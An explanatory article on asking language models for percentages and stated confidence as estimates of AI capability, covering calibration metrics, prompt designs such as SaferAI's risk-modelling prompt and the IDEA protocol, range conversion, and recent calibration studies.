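# Asking language models for percentages and confidence: how reliable the numbers are as measures of capability

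## What the numbers mean and how they are scored

AI researchers often want a judgement that no test has supplied yet, such as how likely a system is to finish a particular programming task or how much of a payroll clerk's weekly work it could take over. One cheap way to get such a judgement is to ask a language model. The researcher writes a three-part prompt that asks the model to reason, then give a percentage, then state how confident it is. Getting judgements from a person or a model through a fixed set of questions is usually called elicitation, though AI testers also use that word for drawing out a model's best performance.

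How reliably a language model's percentages measure what AI can do depends first on what each percentage refers to and whether there is ever an outcome to compare it with. The next step is scoring, which is easier to get wrong than it looks.

### Where the number comes from

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls this stage pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions and to answer in ways people prefer. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for Anthropic's model Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The model produces a written "70%" in the same way as any other text.

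Picking the next token usually involves chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the most probable token should always be picked, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain that this happens because computers round numbers. The same sum done in a different order can come out slightly different, and the order depends on which other requests share the processor. When they ran four models repeatedly, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. If "70" and "80" are both fairly probable as the next token, a second run may well give the other number.

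Researchers cannot lower the temperature on some recent models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had to use the provider's default sampling for Claude Opus 5, which rejects temperature settings, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra. A single reply is therefore one sample from a range of possible replies, so careful researchers ask the same question several times.

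Stated confidence is the probability or confidence level that the model writes out; papers often call it verbalized confidence. Token confidence comes instead from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. For an answer $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_k$, given to a question $q$, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give it as

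$$P(a \mid q)=P(a_1 \mid q)\times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\times\cdots\times P(a_k \mid q, a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}),$$

often with the $k$-th root taken, because a long answer otherwise looks improbable merely for being long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to 0.65, and the cube root is 0.87. Strictly, this is the probability of writing those words, which need not equal the probability that they are true. It also depends on the text that precedes the answer, as Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress.

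A model's stated confidence agrees only loosely with its token confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence in four models with a calibrated confidence derived from token probabilities and found correlations of only 0.32 to 0.43. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after the answer accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. Stated confidence therefore carries some information that token probabilities don't, though that alone does not make it accurate.

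For many commercial models, outsiders can get the model's stated confidence but not its token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned token probabilities, that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not return them.

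### What a percentage can describe

The same "70%" can answer quite different questions, and only some of them have an answer that anyone can look up.

| What the percentage describes | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that an answer already given is right | A model's answer to a chemistry question | The answer key |
| The model's chance of solving a task it has not tried | A program the model has yet to write | An attempt at the task |
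| Another system's test score | A named model's score on a new benchmark | The score, once someone runs the test |
| The share of a task or job that AI can do | The work of a payroll clerk | No agreed outcome; other people's ratings, or records of AI use, as partial comparisons |
| A real-world probability that depends on AI capability | An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid before 2030 | The event, once, after the deadline |

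Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separate in-advance confidence, which a model gives before it tries a task, from after-the-fact confidence in an answer it has already produced. They asked models for a probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks and, separately, had the models do the tasks, so each estimate can be compared with a pass or a fail. A model that reasons in hidden text can solve a short task before it gives its in-advance estimate, so for the single-step tasks they set these models' reasoning budget to zero.

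A percentage can be a probability or an amount. If a model predicts a test score of 70% and the score is 65%, the prediction was 5 points off. If it gives a 70% chance of solving one task and then fails, that failure doesn't show how far off the 70% was, since tasks with a true 70% chance fail three times in ten. The probability that an answer already given is correct is also the model's confidence in that answer, but a predicted test score is separate from the model's confidence in the prediction. A remark such as "high confidence" about a predicted score can be checked by testing whether the errors are smaller where the model makes it.

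Estimates of the share of a job that AI can do are hard to interpret. "AI can do 40% of this job" could mean 40% of the hours or 40% of the listed duties, and the estimate does not specify the quality of the work or the amount of supervision. Running an AI system on a sample of the duties would give a success rate for that sample, which is useful but is a different quantity. Two raters who agree on 40% have shown that they read the question the same way, but they may both be wrong.

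Probabilities of real-world events can in principle be checked against outcomes, but a single outcome is weak evidence. If an event given a 5% probability does not happen, that is also consistent with forecasts of 1% and 20%. Checking such numbers requires many questions that have already resolved, and the assumption that skill on those questions carries over to rarer and more distant events. A question about what would happen if a hypothetical AI system existed may never resolve.

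### Scoring probabilities: ten tasks

Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of ten programming tasks before trying them. It says 90% for six tasks and 60% for the other four. It then solves four of the tasks it rated at 90% and two of those it rated at 60%. Here $c_i$ is the stated probability for task $i$, and $z_i$ is the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies,

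$$\Pr(z=1 \mid c)=c,$$

so that things given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this a population-level property: it belongs to a set of forecasts, and no single forecast can have it or lack it. In the example the average stated probability is 78% and the actual success rate is 60%. Barkan and colleagues use this difference, here 18 percentage points, as their measure of overconfidence.

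Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the same comparison within groups of similar confidence. It sorts the $N$ forecasts into $B$ bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps between success rate and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

The 90% group succeeded 67% of the time, a gap of 0.233 with a weight of 0.6. The 60% group succeeded 50% of the time, a gap of 0.1 with a weight of 0.4. The total is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

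That equals the overall gap only because the model was overconfident on both groups. Had it given 40% to the four harder tasks, ECE with ten bins would still be 0.18, but ECE with a single bin would be 0.10, because underconfidence on the harder tasks would partly cancel overconfidence on the others. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists this dependence on the number of bins among the weaknesses of ECE. Ten tasks are also very few. A model with a true 90% chance of solving each of the six easier tasks would still solve four or fewer about 11% of the time.

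The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. For a forecast of 60%, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The errors over the ten tasks add up to 2.70, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.27. Forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25.

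So the model did slightly worse than a row of coin tosses, and a constant forecast of 60% would have done better still, at 0.24. The reason becomes visible once the score is in three parts. Where all forecasts in a group are identical, and $\bar z$ is the overall success rate,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\bar z(1-\bar z)+\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\bar z)^2.$$

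The model's score of 0.27 is 0.24 + 0.037 − 0.007. Someone who knew only the overall success rate, and gave it for every task, would score 0.24. The model's percentages were too high, which worsened its score by 0.037. The tasks it rated at 90% were a little easier than those it rated at 60%, which improved its score by 0.007. Overconfidence therefore worsened the score about five times as much as the information in its percentages improved it.

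The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If that probability is $p$ and the forecast is $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $c=p$. ECE is not proper. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always giving the base rate, the overall frequency of success, can yield a lower ECE than truthful forecasts that vary from case to case. Varied forecasts spread the cases over many small bins, and in each one the observed frequency differs from the true one by chance. A constant forecast puts all the cases in one bin, where these chance differences average out.

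AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) concerns order only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-}).$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the number given to a success and $c^{-}$ the number given to a failure. The example has six successes and four failures, which make 24 pairs. The success had the higher number in eight pairs, an equal number in twelve and a lower number in four. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (8 + 6)/24 = 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtracting 18 points from every forecast would make the model's average forecast equal its success rate but leave the AUROC at 0.58.

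### Scoring amounts and ranges

For test scores and other amounts, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted value $\hat x_i$ and the actual value $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat x_i-x_i\rvert.$$

If the model in the example had predicted that it would solve 78% of the ten tasks, its error would be 18 points. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) scores forecasts of benchmark results this way, and GPT-5's forecasts were off by about 15 points on average. Such a figure needs a baseline for comparison, and the paper provides the error from predicting the average score every time.

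Mean absolute error does not suit yes-or-no outcomes. On the ten tasks, the overconfident model has a lower error (0.42) than the constant 60% (0.48). Answering 100% for every task would give the lowest error of the three, at 0.40.

Some prompts also ask for a plausible range, the lowest and highest values $l_i$ and $u_i$ that the estimator considers plausible. Coverage is the fraction of ranges that contain the true value:

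$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i\le x_i\le u_i\,].$$

If a model gives ranges that it says have a 90% probability of containing the true value, about nine in ten should contain it. If it puts its success rate between 70% and 85% and the actual rate is 60%, that counts as one miss, but it takes many ranges to tell whether the method is bad or the miss was bad luck. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, should be reported with the width of the ranges, because a range from 0 to 100% always contains the true value.

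### Why one score does not settle it

Four ways of forecasting the same ten tasks, with the same six successes, score as follows.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on six tasks, 60% on four | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 60% on every task | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 50% on every task | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% on each success, 95% on each failure | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The constant 60% has the best ECE and Brier score, but it doesn't distinguish between tasks. The forecasts in the last row are extremely overconfident, but anyone who noticed that 95% meant failure could use them to sort the tasks without a mistake. Which row is best depends on the use. The constant forecast is the best choice for a manager who wants to know how many of the ten tasks will get done, but it doesn't help the manager decide which four to give to a human programmer.

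A real model's stated confidence can be well calibrated on average but useless for telling which answers are wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated confidence of a small image-reading model with a confidence signal taken from inside it. On clean images, the two had similar calibration plots, but the internal signal had an AUROC of 0.92 for spotting errors, while stated confidence had 0.49, no better than guessing. The model was right nearly all the time and nearly always stated the same high confidence, which is enough for a low ECE. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Training a model with a penalty for miscalibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC.

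A high AUROC can also be misleading. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a forecaster that used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer it was supposed to judge. The forecaster reached a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Those scores would be a good result for in-advance confidence, which is mostly a matter of judging difficulty. They would be misleading for after-the-fact confidence, because the forecaster would give the same number to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

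Scores from different sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Forecasting the model's overall success rate for every task gives a Brier score of 0.24 when the model solves 60% of the tasks and 0.05 when it solves 95%, though neither forecast distinguishes the tasks it solves from those it fails. A Brier score therefore means little without the success rate.

*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together because an estimator can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures. Developers rarely publish any of the three. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures.

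## How a prompt for reasoning, a percentage and a confidence is built

The meaning of a model's percentage and confidence depends on the wording of the prompt. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, provides a detailed example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out to estimate how much AI systems add to the harm from cybercrime. The researchers split each criminal scenario into steps and estimate the chance of success at a step for about five levels of AI capability. Human experts can supply these estimates, but a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also put the questions to a language model. The paper includes the prompt they used.

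### The SaferAI prompt

The prompt opens with a system message, a standing instruction given before any question. It assigns the model the role of a world-class expert in AI and cybersecurity who knows the methods of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at forecasting. The message also includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident," with no instruction about how to use this information. The sensible response would be to widen its ranges and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, since the model is not predicting its own success here. But a model could also take the sentence as a reason to lower every estimate.

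The same message asks for well-calibrated estimates and tells the model to use the whole scale from 0 to 100%. It discourages round numbers and words such as "roughly". This makes an answer like 0.46 more likely than 0.45 or 0.5, but the added precision is not evidence that the model can tell 46% from 45%.

The system message ends with a profile of the expert the model should play. Murray and colleagues use five profiles of cybersecurity specialists, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each profile includes a background, a character trait and a way of approaching problems. The model answers once in each role, at a temperature of 1.0 so that the answers vary, and the researchers average the answers.

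Next, the model analyzes one task from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, without giving a percentage. It reads the task's description and any measure of its difficulty, such as how long the fastest human team took to solve it. It lists the steps and skills the task requires. It then works out what else an AI system that could solve the task would probably be able to do, and names the simplest problems that system would still fail to solve. Murray and colleagues added this stage because benchmark descriptions are often only a sentence or a paragraph long.

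The researchers paste the analysis into a final prompt, which contains the question: if this benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can solve consistently, how often would a given type of attacker with access to that system succeed at a given step? For the human experts, the researchers defined "hardest" more exactly, as a task the system solves more than nine times in ten while usually failing at anything harder. The answer is an average over many attempts by people of varying skill against targets with varying defences.

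The model works through five steps before it answers:

1. It restates the analysis of the benchmark task and criticises it where necessary.
2. It sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates.
3. It weighs the arguments and combines them into one estimate.
4. It checks that estimate against the success rate without AI.
5. It states the final probability.

The check in step 4 is partly arithmetic. If attackers succeed 35% of the time without AI and the model's estimate is 46%, the model should check whether it is reasonable for success to rise by 11 percentage points and to become about 1.3 times as frequent. The check also includes the question "Wait, does this actually make sense?", and the model may change anything it wrote earlier.

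The reply ends with five items: a final probability, a minimum, a maximum, a confidence in the range and a short rationale. A model might give 0.46, 0.31, 0.68 and 0.80 for the first four. The minimum can be below the 35% that attackers achieve without AI, because the prompt includes a reminder that an AI system's mistakes waste time and may go unnoticed.

The system message and the final prompt give conflicting instructions about the range. The system message requires any credible interval (a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability) to be a 90% interval. The final prompt asks for the lowest and highest plausible values and lets the model state its own confidence that the true average lies between them. A model that followed both instructions would always state a confidence of 0.90. An answer of 0.80 means the model did not treat its minimum and maximum as a 90%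 interval, so anyone who uses the ranges has to check the stated confidence each time.

### Four questions for human experts

The last part of the prompt closely follows a method for questioning people. The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four stages: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a combination of the most useful steps from earlier protocols, intended for ecologists and conservationists who need numbers that nobody has measured. When Murray and colleagues question human experts, they use its four-question format. For each quantity they ask for

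1. the lowest plausible value,
2. the highest plausible value,
3. the best guess, and
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the interval captures the true value.

The prompt asks for the limits before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the limits, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. Asking for the limits first makes them consider what could push the value down, and then what could push it up, before they commit to a best guess. The first three questions also begin with "realistically", which steers experts away from limits that could never be exceeded. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* describes a related method that asks first for absolute limits, about which the expert is 100% sure, and then for narrower realistic ones.

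The question about confidence is there to reduce overconfidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which experts were less overconfident when they had to choose their own confidence level than when they were given a fixed one, such as 90%. Because these levels differ, the analyst then converts all the ranges to a common level.

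Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a particular reef, and scored the answers when the data arrived. They converted every range to 80% confidence and showed each person their converted figures next to the rest of their group's. The participants discussed the figures by email for ten days and could then revise their answers. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 45 changed at least one estimate.

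The SaferAI prompt keeps the four questions but leaves out the discussion. The five simulated experts never see each other's answers, and no one shows the model its converted range and asks whether it still agrees. All five experts also come from the same trained model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove shared mistakes.

The corrections were designed for errors in human judgment. A language model could have a similar anchoring problem, since each number it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. In the SaferAI prompt, the range comes before the estimate during the reasoning, although the estimate comes first in the final list.

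### Two other formats

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* uses a much shorter prompt to collect predictions for EvalCast, its set of published benchmark results. The model receives the name of the AI system under test, the type of score and a description of the benchmark with its name removed. It predicts a score from 0 to 100 and gives a rationale listing the features that should raise or lower the score. For example, guessing among five answer options should give 20%, worked examples in the prompt should raise the score, and an unfamiliar subject should lower it. In another version, the model can first search for related papers up to four times.

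After predicting the score, the model reviews its reasoning and picks one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "Almost no chance" through "Better than even" to "Almost certain". These phrases suit an answer that is either right or wrong, but a predicted score is nearly always wrong by some amount. If a model predicts 68 and picks "Likely", the prompt doesn't specify whether that means likely to be within 2 points or within 20. The phrases can still be useful for ranking predictions, and the researchers check whether the more confident ones have smaller errors. They caution that this would not show that the confidence is calibrated.

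Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used another format. The prompt repeats, word for word, a question from a survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. There is no system message and no expert role. The model must give only the following, in this order: a probability, lower and upper bounds that it is 90% confident contain the probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of at most 150 words.

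A model produces text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the number cannot have influenced it. If the model does not reason in hidden text before it replies, Kauk's format therefore collects a justification of the number, not the reasoning that led to it. The EvalCast paper describes a brief rationale followed by an estimate, but its printed prompt has the same problem because it lists the prediction first.

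| | Murray and colleagues | *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* | Kauk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Average success rate at one step | Benchmark score | Probability of a single event |
| Written reasoning | Five steps before the answer | Rationale, listed after the prediction | Explanation after the numbers |
| Range | Lowest and highest plausible values | None | Lower and upper bounds |
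| Confidence | The model chooses a number for its range | One of ten phrases | Fixed at 90% |

The SaferAI prompt asks for a range around an average success rate, which could be measured. The range in Kauk's prompt looks similar but doesn't surround anything measurable. If the AI system in the SaferAI prompt existed and enough people tried the step, we could check whether their success rate fell inside the range. The width of the range doesn't depend on how much individual attempts vary. For example, if half the attackers are skilled and nearly always succeed, and the other half are unskilled and nearly always fail, an estimator who knows this mix could give a very narrow range around 50%.

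The probability of a single event such as human extinction never becomes known, so nobody can score a 90% interval around it. IDEA's three-question format for one-off events leaves out the question about confidence. It still asks for lower and upper bounds, because they make people think harder about the best estimate.

### Converting a range to another confidence level

Ranges at different confidence levels are not comparable until someone converts them. Take the reply with a best estimate of 0.46, a range from 0.31 to 0.68 and a confidence of 0.80. Hemming and colleagues stretch each side of the range in proportion. If $b$ is the best estimate, $l$ and $u$ are the bounds, $m$ is the stated confidence and $j$ is the level the analyst wants, the new bounds are

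$$l_j=b-(b-l)\,\frac{j}{m},\qquad u_j=b+(u-b)\,\frac{j}{m}.$$

For a 90% range, $j/m$ is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The lower side grows from 0.15 to 0.169 and the upper side from 0.22 to 0.248, so the new range runs from 0.29 to 0.71.

The method is easy to apply, but it assumes that probability is spread evenly on each side of the best estimate. Stretching the same range to 100% gives 0.27 to 0.74, as if nothing outside those limits were possible. The method can also produce impossible values. For example, a best estimate of 0.05 with a range from 0.01 to 0.15 at 60% confidence becomes a 90% range that starts at −0.01. Hemming and colleagues cut off bounds that fell outside the possible values.

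The alternative is to fit a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that set its shape. They treat the best estimate as the mode, the peak of the curve. In the example this gives two conditions,

$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+\beta-2}=0.46,\qquad \Pr(0.31\le X\le 0.68)=0.80,$$

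where $X$ is the unknown success rate. They hold when $\alpha$ is about 5.6 and $\beta$ about 6.4. The middle 90% of this curve runs from about 0.24 to 0.70.

The lower bound is now 5 points below the one from the linear method. The model's range extends further above the best estimate than below it, but the fitted curve is nearly symmetrical. So of the 20% of probability outside the original range, about 13 points fall below 0.31 and only 7 above 0.68. The model's answer doesn't specify how to divide those 20 points. An analyst could equally put 10 on each side, but the beta distribution would then peak near 0.49 instead of at the best estimate. A beta distribution has two parameters, which are generally too few to match a best estimate and both bounds.

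| Method | 90% range | Peak of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear stretching | 0.29 to 0.71 | None |
| Beta distribution with its peak at the best estimate | 0.24 to 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Beta distribution with 10% on each side of the range | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.49 |

Hemming and colleagues note that the four questions don't specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the remaining probability is split above and below the range. They used the linear method mainly so that people could compare their ranges in discussion, and in their experience fitting a curve made little difference to those comparisons. The choice matters more when the ranges are used in a calculation. Murray and colleagues draw thousands of random values from their curves and multiply the probabilities of successive steps, so assumptions about the ends of each curve affect the final risk estimate.

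### What "confidence: 80%" can mean

All of this works because the SaferAI prompt specifies what the confidence refers to. Many simpler prompts would contain only a request for a percentage and a confidence, and the reply would be something like "46%, confidence 80%". If the 80% is the chance that a range contains the true value, it can't be interpreted without the range, which could be 45% to 47% or 20% to 75%.

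The 80% could instead describe the strength of the evidence, which British intelligence analysts report separately from probability. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, probability is the likelihood that a statement is true, while analytical confidence concerns how sound and stable the basis for that judgement is. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and express probability with phrases such as "likely" (about 55% to 75%) and "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%). The EvalCast list also includes "Likely" and "Highly likely", but uses them to describe confidence in a predicted score.

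The 80% could also describe how little the estimate would change if the model thought longer or learned more. Suppose one tester has seen an AI system solve 50 of 100 similar tasks and another has seen it solve one of two. Both might estimate its success rate at 50%. If each then sees two more failures, the first tester's estimate falls to 49% and the second's to 25%.

In that example the stable estimate also has more evidence behind it, but that isn't always the case. A model that has memorised a widely repeated figure may give it every time, however long it reasons, even if the figure began as someone's guess. An estimate of the best current score on a benchmark can be based on excellent data and still be out of date after the next model release.

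*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to make the numbers reflect missing evidence. Its example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. Depending on what is on the unseen sides, the true probability could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

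Lohn records such a judgement as a "confidence triplet" of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will occur ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is $C/(C+N)$, so very different triplets can give the same probability. A 25% probability of catastrophe could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which includes no ignorance, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost all ignorance.

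To find the ignorance, Lohn suggests asking, among other questions, what fraction of the necessary information the expert has. If the 80% in "46%, confidence 80%" were that fraction for a single attempt, the ignorance would be 0.20, and the other 0.80 would divide into 0.37 for success and 0.43 for failure. The support for success would then be 0.37, and its plausibility would be 0.57, which is 1 minus the 0.43 for failure. Lohn warns that these two figures can't always be read as limits on a probability, although they look like a range around 46%. They also differ from the 0.31 and 0.68 in the SaferAI example.

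The meaning given to a percentage can change a result severalfold. Lohn combines the judgements of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance, the combined certainty of catastrophe is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the result is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the combination rule.

Lohn therefore recommends asking for the probability, then asking how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. Both questions fit easily into a prompt for a language model. The answers would be no easier to verify than the probability, and Lohn accepts that they may be less accurate, because analysts have had far more practice with probabilities.

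## Tests of confidence in answers already given

A model's confidence in its own answer is the easiest kind to check. The researcher picks questions with known answers, has the model answer each one and state the probability that its answer is right, and marks the answers. A few hundred questions are enough for a rough ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

### The first studies

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. After this training, the stated numbers matched its accuracy fairly well. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability it gave the word "True" as its confidence. Large models were well calibrated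 on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

Both studies predate ChatGPT and the chat training most models now get. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested chat-trained models and found that their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token confidence, though the comparison depends on how researchers ask for each number. Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was still too high, possibly because models imitate how people express it. More capable models tended to be better calibrated.

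### Recent models

On some tests the best recent models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had one minute per question and could search the web, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

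Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and the same constant forecast would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's percentages improved on the constant forecast by far more than Gemini's did. Some of that improvement is easy to get on this test, because the kiosk question obviously calls for a guess. The stronger models also stated 25% on such questions, but they guessed right much more often than that, so they were underconfident.

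Other tests show large gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked five models questions about data tables. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, quizzed newer models on images of charts, using 34 questions, each in three variants.

| Test | Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
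|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables | GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% |
| Data tables | DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% |
| Data tables | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Chart quiz | GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Chart quiz | Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Chart quiz | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the chart quiz, but a model that always states 98% will look that way on any quiz where it gets nearly every question right. Sánchez also ran a harder test in which models had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents. On the seven questions that needed the most look-ups, with irrelevant documents mixed in, six models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez reports that the models were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

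On the data tables, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same ECE (0.234 and 0.235), but their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.81, so only Gemini's confidence would help a user find its mistakes.

The largest errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the first models tested got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. This error measure is like ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures for February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.9% right with an error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% with an error of 46, and GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% with an error of 49.

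The errors may be smaller because models answer more questions correctly, even if they are no more cautious. If a model always states 90%, raising its accuracy from 10% to 45% cuts its error from 80 to 45 points. Gemini's error of 50 points is the same as if it had stated 96% on every question.

The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of those 200 questions, it would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

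In other subjects too, models' stated confidence is least accurate when it is high. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that, for almost all models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest in answers they rated with high or very high confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat-trained models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage, so their numbers barely vary.

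### The same answer from the model or from the user

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Each question was shown to a model with an answer filled in, which appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The model then gave a percentage for its confidence that the answer was correct.

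Across six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2 it was 11 points. The difference was larger when models chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high" instead of a percentage, at 27 points for the open-weight models and 22 for GPT-5.2.

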